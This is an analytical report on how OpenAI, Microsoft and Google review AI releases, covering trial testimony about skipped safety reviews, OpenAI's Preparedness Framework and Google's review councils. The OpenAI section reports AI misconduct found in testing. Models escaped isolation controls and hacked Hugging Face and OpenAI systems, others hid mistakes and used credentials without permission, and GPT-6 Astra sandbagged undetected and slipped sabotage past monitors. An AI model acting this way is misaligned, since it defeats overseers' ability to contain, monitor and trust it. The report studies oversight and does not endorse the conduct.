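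Altman also had not told the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT in November 2022, TechCrunch reported in its account of the trial. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony needs some caution, but McCauley made a similar complaint. According to TechCrunch, she told the court that directors lacked confidence in the information they received and so could not make informed decisions.

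Some people blamed the directors as well. Sue Yoon, a former board member, told The New Yorker that they were inexperienced. McCauley did call for more scrutiny in an email to the others, but part-time directors cannot request the paperwork behind every statement an executive makes. It would be simpler for the safety board to send its decisions straight to the directors, so that the chief executive is not the only person reporting them.

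Approval would not have proved that a feature was safe, either. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial as it happened, reported Toner's view that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. This is faint praise, but it comes from one of Altman's critics and suggests that the reviews improved.

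### GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she said this was false. The jury saw her recorded deposition on May 6, 2026. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, based on The New Yorker's reporting.

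The New Yorker reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, in a Slack message at the time. Kwon replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression." Murati then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to a summary of her testimony by AI Directory, a website about AI products.

Kwon's message is the best piece of evidence in this episode because he wrote it before the lawsuit and still worked for OpenAI when The New Yorker published it. It supports Murati's claim that the legal department had not said what Altman said it had. Altman could have lied or misunderstood a conversation with Kwon, and a short message expressing confusion is consistent with both.

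The episode also appears in a 52-page memo about Altman that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent to three other directors in the fall of 2023. One section is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The memo is not independent evidence of the episode. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy of a court record from October 2025, Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

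Sutskever said he had believed at the time that he knew these things, but had only known them secondhand. He concluded that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The directors had more reason than most to investigate, since they were considering whether to dismiss the chief executive. Sutskever's memo suggested people they could talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up.

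Murati's account contradicts the claim by Musk's lawyer that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. Her account is the better evidence because she was the executive who handled the matter, she was under oath, and she had no obvious reason to protect Altman. If Murati is right, GPT-4 Turbo was nearly released without a safety review but did go through one.

An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". The model apparently went through review, so the exchange may not have affected anyone who used it. But the model reached the safety board because Murati doubted what the chief executive had told her and checked. A less senior manager might have accepted his word. An exemption would have been odd even if the lawyers had approved it, because a lawyer can say whether a contract or policy requires a review but not whether the model is safe without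 one.

### A confusion in the trial coverage

Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* merges the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo with the India test. According to the article, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo had legal clearance to skip the safety board before its launch in India. This version is almost impossible because the employee told McCauley about the India breach in December 2022, before OpenAI had released even the original GPT-4, and the exchange about GPT-4 Turbo took place in 2023.

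According to the same article, Musk's lawyer asked separately about a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested without a safety review, which matches Campbell's account of India. There were therefore two incidents, and the claim about the legal department was not about India. McCauley or the reporter may have conflated the two.

Other reports of the trial conflict in similar ways. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* says Murati recalled that Musk was "creating chaos" among top executives. Khaleej Times applies the same words to Altman, which fits the rest of Murati's testimony much better.

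### Altman's dismissal and the replies in court

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The India test was one of the red flags behind the decision, according to TechCrunch. The New Yorker found no single decisive piece of evidence in Sutskever's memos, which describe an accumulation of incidents, many of them unrelated to safety reviews.

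Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned in less than five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats for dismissing Altman, not for asking about safety reviews, but the board no longer included the director who had checked the approvals or the one who had heard about India.

Some of the people who later testified about these lapses had wanted Altman to come back in 2023. Murati said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared the company would fall apart. Campbell signed the employees' letter because she thought the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Their support for Altman then makes it harder to dismiss their testimony as the product of an old grudge.

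Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI for staff and money. Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, which would give him a reason not to harm it.

In the parts of the trial that touched on the safety board, OpenAI's lawyers asked how much the witnesses knew and how OpenAI compared with its rivals. They did not try to show that every review had taken place. One lawyer got Sutskever to admit to secondhand knowledge. Campbell agreed under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company, though she called this speculative. The comparison was irrelevant to what happened in India. OpenAI also argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor.

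Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) describes how Altman had to answer claims in court that he was a habitual liar. According to Axios, much of his testimony was about Musk, who he said had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. He told The New Yorker that the criticism of his conduct came from his tendency, especially early in his career, to avoid conflict too much. This could explain why a chief executive might tell an impatient colleague that a review was unnecessary, but it is a less convincing explanation for telling directors that reviewers had approved something when they had not.

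Microsoft was also a defendant. Lopatto reported that its lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they described. That was a fair point about OpenAI's boardroom and Altman's conversation with Murati, but not about the India test, which Microsoft ran.

David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert for Musk's side, argued that a company should carry out any review its rules require, whether or not the product turns out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reported his view that directors could not accept a chief executive who skipped a review and misled others about it. McCauley told the court that OpenAI's internal governance failures were a reason for stronger government regulation. The court dismissed Musk's claims without having to decide whether either was right.

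The safety board did not reject anything that executives then did anyway in any of the three episodes, so none was an override. In India, Microsoft did not wait for the review, and the other two disputes were about whether a review had happened or needed to. It is therefore unknown whether the board could have stopped a launch that both companies wanted. The companies have not published the number of reviews the board completed, so no one can calculate how often they bypassed it.

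### The safety board's current status

It is unclear whether the joint safety board still exists. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve, and the companies have since changed the terms of their partnership. OpenAI also finished converting to a for-profit company in October 2025.

OpenAI has built release oversight that does not depend on Microsoft. Its February 2025 update on safety commitments describes its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of directors, created in May 2024, that oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). These bodies could replace the joint board or work alongside it. If they have replaced it, Microsoft can still refuse to put an OpenAI model into its own products, but it no longer has a formal role in deciding whether OpenAI should release it.

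## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's most capable models and advises executives on whether they are safe enough to release. OpenAI created it in December 2023, a month after the directors dismissed Altman, in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Unlike the joint board with Microsoft, the group has published rules, so it is fairly clear what it should do with a model, but there is much less evidence of what it has done.

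The rules in force are in the second version of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but apparently had not published it by early December. In May 2026, the company also issued its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. That document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company decides on releases, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

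### Members and powers

The members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes them more narrowly as safety leaders. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and the chair makes final decisions for the group when needed. The framework does not name the members or state how many there are.

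OpenAI gives members one-year terms to bring in new people. With terms this short, a member who objects to an important launch may soon need to be reappointed by the executive who wanted the launch.

The group advises on releases but can decide a few questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm, and can demand more thorough tests. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. That power would have been useful in 2023, when Altman and Murati disagreed over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Under the current rules, the group could settle the question so that the legal department or a chief technology officer wouldn't have to.

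### From test results to a recommendation

The framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Any release that could plausibly reach a threshold needs a review, unless an earlier safeguards report already addresses the risk. These releases include every frontier model meant for the public, some agents that only employees use, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

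Testers begin with automated tests. For each one, OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals. They then send the group a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or outside experts.

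If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. It must cover both misuse by people and harm the model does without being asked. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

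Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless delays, but executives already have strong reasons to worry about delays, and the group might be more useful if it left that concern to them.

The group also considers what other companies have released. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The argument for this rule is that withholding an ability achieves little once anyone can get it elsewhere. But several companies could each use the others' releases as a reason to lower their standards.

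Many harms are outside the group's remit because they fall short of the framework's definition of severe harm. For example, the group would probably not handle a chatbot that gave a few users dangerous medical advice, even though this would be a serious problem for the company. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and assigned it to other policies.

### Who decides

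The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk and can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster" the decision. So the group can determine that a model needs a review, but the rules apparently let the chief executive release the model before the review is over.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has access to information about the process, can review decisions, and can require reports from executives. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a launch, or provide for the committee to receive the group's recommendations automatically. In 2022, OpenAI's directors learned of the India test only because an employee mentioned it. Directors now have a clearer right to ask for information, but they must still know about an issue before they can ask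 about it.

Employees offer another check, because any of them can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. An override would therefore be hard to hide inside the company. Outsiders can see less, since OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for releasing a major model, but not the group's recommendation.

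The Frontier Governance Framework gives the group a small role in legal compliance. The framework uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and covers manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI must document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and the group's recommendations inform that document. The group can propose changes to the framework, but the legal department manages them. Directors on the Safety and Security Committee see any important change.

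### One week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to use the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

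A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a more favorable account. The team had practiced for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities so it could start testing as soon as the model was ready. In April the team had agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. The team member thought a week had been enough but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

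OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognized that the launch had been stressful. She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI also told the organizers of an international reporting scheme that more than 100 outside testers had worked on GPT-4o, with access to various versions over several months. This does not contradict the complaint, which was about catastrophic-risk tests on the nearly finished model.

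OpenAI consulted the Safety Advisory Group about GPT-4o, and no one has reported that it overruled the group. The preparedness team warned the group's members beforehand that they would have little time to analyze the results. If they had found a problem, the fallback would have let executives realistically keep the launch date and change the model. But the review would have missed a problem that took ten days to notice. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

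### The Hugging Face incident and the staff warnings

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during internal tests of the models' hacking ability. Nobody had told them to target the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the testers had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

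OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model involved. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. The new system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

The incident exposed a weakness in the timing of the group's work. Its review of a release starts with test results, but here the testing itself caused the damage. The framework allows a review during development if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk, but that is little help if the company underestimates the model. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous year, all of which happened during training or evaluation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials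 Without Permission* (2026).

Months before the break-in, two employees told top executives they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the employees' emails, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprinted part of the Times's report on September 29.

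The emails make Pachocki's explanation less satisfying. OpenAI may well have underestimated the model, but its executives had also heard that the monitoring was inadequate and cited the release schedule as a reason to continue. The reporters read the messages, so this part doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees.

It is unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group heard about the warnings. If its members agreed with the two employees and executives went ahead anyway, the executives overrode the group. If the executives never told the group about the warnings, it lacked information it needed to judge OpenAI's safeguards. In the framework, OpenAI also promises to investigate reports of possible violations, but it is unclear whether anyone treated these emails as such a report.

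### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was already preparing GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. By early August the company thought Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and planned to have government agencies and safety organizations examine the model.

The evidence of Astra's hacking ability was strong. It got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have memorized some of those flaws from its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also watched it break through the defenses of a well-protected browser and operating system.

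OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes less alarming results in biology. Astra scored below the preset threshold on all four current tests for Critical ability. OpenAI called these thresholds preliminary and had surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of them. Someone still had to judge how much weight to give a score just below or well above a threshold, and the framework assigns that kind of judgment to the group.

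On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

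When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI relied partly on monitoring to make Astra safe enough to release, so the group should have considered how much these results weakened that safeguard. Less than a week after the release, the company added a note to the system card saying that the lack of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in every setting.

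OpenAI presents the findings as its own in both the September 1 announcement and the system card's safety overview, and neither mentions a recommendation from the group. Readers of those summaries cannot tell whether the group endorsed the release, asked for the extra safeguards, or had objections that executives rejected.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A staged release like this is one of the options the Safety Advisory Group can recommend. Later that month OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Under the framework, a major new feature needs another review if it makes the earlier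 reports out of date, and dots seem to be good candidates for one.

### A threshold without a finished standard

OpenAI's handling of Astra is hard to reconcile with the framework's rule that the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework contains detailed examples for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update.

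After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher security requirements, and restarted the largest on August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

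On a generous reading, the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, though OpenAI had not yet added them to its framework. OpenAI also formally found that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient on the same day, so by its own account the model never lacked sufficient safeguards once it was confirmed as Critical. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra in early August, when it already suspected the model was Critical, and published a standard before continuing.

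This matters because advisers can object more easily when a written standard supports them. If the standard is still changing while they review the model, executives can more easily argue that the safeguards are good enough. The framework says the group should review proposed changes to its rules and make a recommendation. It is unknown whether the group did so for the requirements OpenAI adopted that August.

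### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about a month after Astra's release. On October 8 they published a letter they had sent to the company's leaders. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. They argued that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

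Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

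If the disappearing messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can easily show whether they contained secrets. A company that builds models with dangerous abilities has good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders. But the dismissals could also discourage legitimate conversations, particularly among people who had just read that executives brushed aside two colleagues' internal warnings.

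The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group no role in personnel decisions. It is unknown whether anyone consulted the group about the dismissals, or whether any of the three had advised it or prepared evidence for it. The dismissals could still affect the group's work, because it depends on employees who are willing to report bad results.

### The letter from House Democrats and the model pause

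Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman a letter dated October 29 about the dismissals and the earlier warnings. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' emails in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13.

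The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked OpenAI to keep a pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight. According to the letter, the pause covered training, testing and the models' use of tools. This pause was probably separate from the two-week pause in August, since OpenAI had restarted its largest training run before the end of that month.

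OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a disadvantage against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. It is unclear when the pause began, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or whether the group will have a say in ending it. A company gives up something valuable when it stops work on its best models, so evidence that the group had asked for the pause would be the best sign yet of its influence.

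Outside evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce started work at OpenAI in November, a step toward the oversight the lawmakers wanted. OpenAI's plans for their work include discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. But their job is to assess the company's models and safeguards, which does not give them the power to keep a model paused.

OpenAI is also working on rules for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says these documents should ideally become as thorough as the safety cases other industries use, but admits that this will be difficult for AI. If the rewritten framework sends the documents to the Safety Advisory Group, the group's members could object before training continues, instead of waiting for the results of tests that may themselves be dangerous.

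## Google's AI Principles reviews and the Advanced Technology Review Council

Google created its review process in 2018, years before it had a chatbot to release, mainly to decide which uses of AI to pursue. Reviewers applied the company's AI Principles, which then consisted of seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Staff handled most cases, and the hardest went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives that, unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, could approve or refuse a product.

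### The three tiers

In December 2018 Google described three groups in its review process. The Responsible Innovation team ran the process day to day and made the first assessment of each case. Above it were senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, and above them was the executives' council. 9to5Google noted at the time that Google did not publicly name the leaders or members of any of the groups. Jen Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team that year after helping to write the principles, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team started with about six full-time employees and drew on ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time.

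By 2021 the tiers had changed. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, the first tier was now the product teams, which had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The Responsible Innovation team was in the second tier, alongside committees for particular parts of the business. The top tier was publicly named the Advanced Technology Review Council. Google credited it with a decision from 2018, so it was almost certainly the unnamed council of that year.

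Product teams can fix problems earlier than any outside reviewer, but they also have the most to gain from a launch. Moving the first assessment to them therefore made the second tier of review more important as a check.

Some of the second-tier committees could decide cases themselves. Google created a Health Ethics Committee in 2020, with members from bioethics, medicine, law, privacy and business. A year later it added a Health Ethics Cafe, where any employee could discuss a problem informally, and the hardest questions went to the committee. The committee also dealt with Google's Covid-19 Community Mobility Reports, which tracked people's movements during the pandemic. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes how it set a policy for possibly ending the reports if the data became less reliable.

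Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organizations, had one committee that reviewed its own AI products and another that reviewed early-stage deals for custom systems. The deal committee consisted of four senior executives who had to agree on every decision, so any one of them could hold up either an approval or a refusal. When they disagreed, the committee could escalate the deal.

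### From a request to a precedent

According to Google's summary of the process, any team could start a review by asking for advice, and reviewers also looked through upcoming research papers, product ideas and other projects to find ones to review. They weighed each project's best and worst outcomes by scale, severity and likelihood. If a project went ahead, they could recommend tests, such as a check for unfair bias.

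The first route depended on teams coming forward. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, said that some teams actively sought ethics reviews but were the exception. He cited YouTube and Safe Search, whose teams hear from customers when something goes wrong. He said this although he thought Google's work on AI ethics was heading in the right direction. Google reported that its Assistant, Ads, YouTube and Search teams all requested reviews in 2022. Both accounts could be true if teams behind a few of the largest products request reviews and many smaller teams do not.

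A different danger in reviewing research is that a company may object to a paper because it is embarrassing. In January 2022, Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, publish a paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest AI models. According to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, reviewers asked him for substantial changes. He refused and released the paper through École Polytechnique instead. It is unclear whether these reviewers belonged to the AI Principles process or to Google's separate research review, which the company had revised in 2021 after a prominent researcher left.

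Google's decisions on credit show how a precedent develops. The company had been concerned since 2017 that AI could judge borrowers unfairly. In 2019, Google Cloud's product committee considered building a tool to assess creditworthiness but decided against it because the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by race or gender. The committee reconsidered in mid-2020 and reached the same decision.

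Customers were asking Google Cloud to build custom systems for assessing creditworthiness. The deal committee examined each proposal separately in 2020 and turned down many. Cloud then paused all such custom work until it could reduce the risks, and Google reported in 2021 that the pause was still in force. Under the pause, a salesperson proposing a system for a new bank customer had to argue against a policy instead of a single earlier decision.

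The committees repeatedly turned down business that customers offered, which is good evidence that they had some power. However, Google says the deal committee declined "many" of the proposals, so some may have gone ahead before the pause. The pause covered systems that Google would build for a customer, so a bank could presumably still rent computing power from Google and build its own.

### The executives' council

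Google described the Advanced Technology Review Council as a rotating committee of senior executives from its product, research and business divisions. Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a reprint of a New York Times report from January 2023, names two of its members: Jeff Dean, then the senior vice president for research and AI, and Kent Walker, the president of global affairs and chief legal officer. Because membership rotated, they may not have taken part in every earlier decision.

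The council handled escalated cases and those most likely to set a precedent. It could also approve individual products and write policies that covered several parts of the company. Like the vice presidents on Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, its members could make a division comply but also ran businesses that wanted to launch AI products.

In 2021 the council ruled that research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could continue cautiously but that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review. This was stricter than waiting for a team to ask for advice. Still, the council required only that a review take place, and Google did not say who could launch a model if the reviewers objected. That question became urgent when Google launched its Bard chatbot in March 2023.

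OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the council met less than two weeks later to discuss Google's plans. According to slides seen by The New York Times, it reviewed products due at the company's conference the following May, including Image Generation Studio, which creates and edits pictures, and a third version of AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out prototypes. The slides also listed different standards for different products. For a planned demonstration of a chatbot in Google's search engine, the priorities were accuracy, safety and removing misinformation. For other products, Google would try to curb problems such as hate and misinformation rather than prevent them. It is unknown whether the council chose these standards or was only told about them.

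Gennai attended a council meeting after ChatGPT's release, possibly the same one. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she described it as "Kent talking at the A.T.R.C. execs". Walker asked the executives to speed up AI projects, telling them that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Gennai said some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards.

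The council's job was to weigh business opportunities against ethical risks, and Walker, one of its members, had just told the others which side the chief executive favored. This is a concern even though it is reasonable for a council of executives to hear the company's priorities, and a fast review can still be thorough. Gennai's account is fairly strong evidence because she was in the room and was speaking to her own staff, not to a reporter.

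The council is easy to confuse with Google's short-lived Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, presented that panel of outsiders as an addition to the internal process. When he ended the panel, he promised that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions, and the executives' council continued.

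### The decision on face recognition

In 2018 Google had to decide whether its Cloud division should sell a general-purpose face recognition interface that other companies could build into their own software. Google's software would match the faces, but each customer would choose whose faces to look for and why. The same interface could help a family sort its photographs or help the police identify people at a protest.

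Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer face recognition. The council agreed and advised the division to work on narrower products. When Google announced the decision that December, it said it would hold off until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. It set no deadline and did not rule out selling face recognition later.

Google Cloud later brought the council a narrower product, Celebrity Recognition, which it had spent several years developing in consultation with people inside and outside the company. The council approved its release after BSR, which advises companies on human rights, assessed its effects. The product identifies only famous people, so a shop could not use it to look for a suspected thief, and a government could not use it to find an unknown protester. Celebrities still have privacy interests, but they already appear in public far more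 than most people do.

The 2018 decision therefore became a precedent that kept the general product off the market and showed Cloud what kind of product might be acceptable. Microsoft's reviewers similarly rejected face recognition at traffic stops but allowed a trial of it inside prisons.

Google says it refused the general product "despite potential business opportunities", and this is the clearest known case in which its council gave up revenue on ethical grounds. It is weaker evidence that the council could restrain a determined executive, because the proposal to hold back came from Cloud's own reviewers and there is no report that the division's leaders fought it.

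### Image generators and other cases

Google's reviewers worried that Parti and Imagen, two models that generated images from written descriptions, could produce deepfakes, violent or pornographic images and stereotypes. Google at first blocked the models from generating any people, even in tests by its own staff. Employees complained, particularly because other companies' models had no such limit, and Google later loosened the restriction.

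Researchers then looked for a safer compromise. They generated 20,000 artificial faces and tested whether existing software could pick out the ones that looked like photographs. The software worked well, so Google began to allow pictures of people as long as no face looked real. This lowered the risk that someone would mistake an image for a photograph of a real person, but it did not address stereotypes. Google's early tests found that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when showing people in different jobs. In 2022 the company decided not to release the model to the public without further safeguards.

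A year later Google was willing to offer realistic images of people. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes how the company weighed the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators who need good pictures. It decided to offer the technology with strict testing, filters and other guardrails. Better safeguards may have justified the change, but rivals had been offering such images for some time, and Google had declared AI an urgent priority after ChatGPT's success. The company does not explain how much each factor mattered, or whether the Advanced Technology Review Council took part in the decision.

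Other cases ended in milder conditions. In 2018 the reviewers considered research on visual speech recognition, which works out what people are saying from their lip movements. It could help people with disabilities, but also eavesdroppers. Google modified the project so that the researchers clearly set out the benefits and the model's limitations. This alone seems unlikely to stop a determined eavesdropper, though the limitations themselves might.

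Reviewers sometimes had to decide whether a project fell under one of Google's bans. Dynamic World, released in 2022, uses satellite images to map forests, crops, buildings and other land cover in near real time. Watching the Earth from space could count as surveillance, so the reviewers used new guidelines that the Responsible Innovation team was testing. They considered the system's purpose, then who would use it, then what safeguards could limit the harm. Google had also concluded, with BSR's help, that acceptable surveillance must at least be legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. The reviewers judged that Dynamic World's social benefit outweighed its possible harm.

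These guidelines also show how much the written principles left to reviewers' judgment. Google banned surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but admitted in 2022 that countries often disagree about what surveillance is and that social norms change quickly. A reviewer could probably find a norm to justify either approving or refusing a project.

### What the case counts measure

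Google first reported about 100 reviews, which covered only six months. For 2022, it reported only that its central team had conducted "hundreds". The number more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, which implies roughly 250 or fewer in 2022. Most of the 2023 reviews were of products that used generative AI, and by then Google was reviewing all its generative AI projects.

Google reviewed some products more than once, so there were more reviews than products. LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google opened to some outsiders through AI Test Kitchen, had gone through 11 reviews by late 2022. Google said it was taking care with LaMDA because of concerns about fairness, accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in a machine. The 11 reviews could mean that the reviewers were thorough or that the developers kept changing the product, but they don't show that anyone was ready to stop it.

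In 2022 Google said that before a launch, a reviewer might give approval, approve with recommendations, or call for a more thorough rework. Its earlier summary of the process had also included a decision not to pursue a project. Refusal was still possible, since Google held back Imagen that same year, but it was no longer among the standard results. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. For example, delaying a diagnostic tool for doctors could leave some patients undiagnosed.

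One common condition was to publish a model card or data card, a short document that describes what a system or dataset contains and how well it works. The number of reviews that led to one rose by 68% in a year. A card can warn other developers that a model performs badly for some groups, but it burdens a product team much less than a delay or redesign, so it is a poor measure of how hard the reviewers pushed.

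Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) opens with a page of results that includes more than 300 research papers and $120 million for AI education, but no figure for reviews. By the time the report was published, Google had reorganized the teams that did the reviews.

### The reorganization of 2022 to 2024

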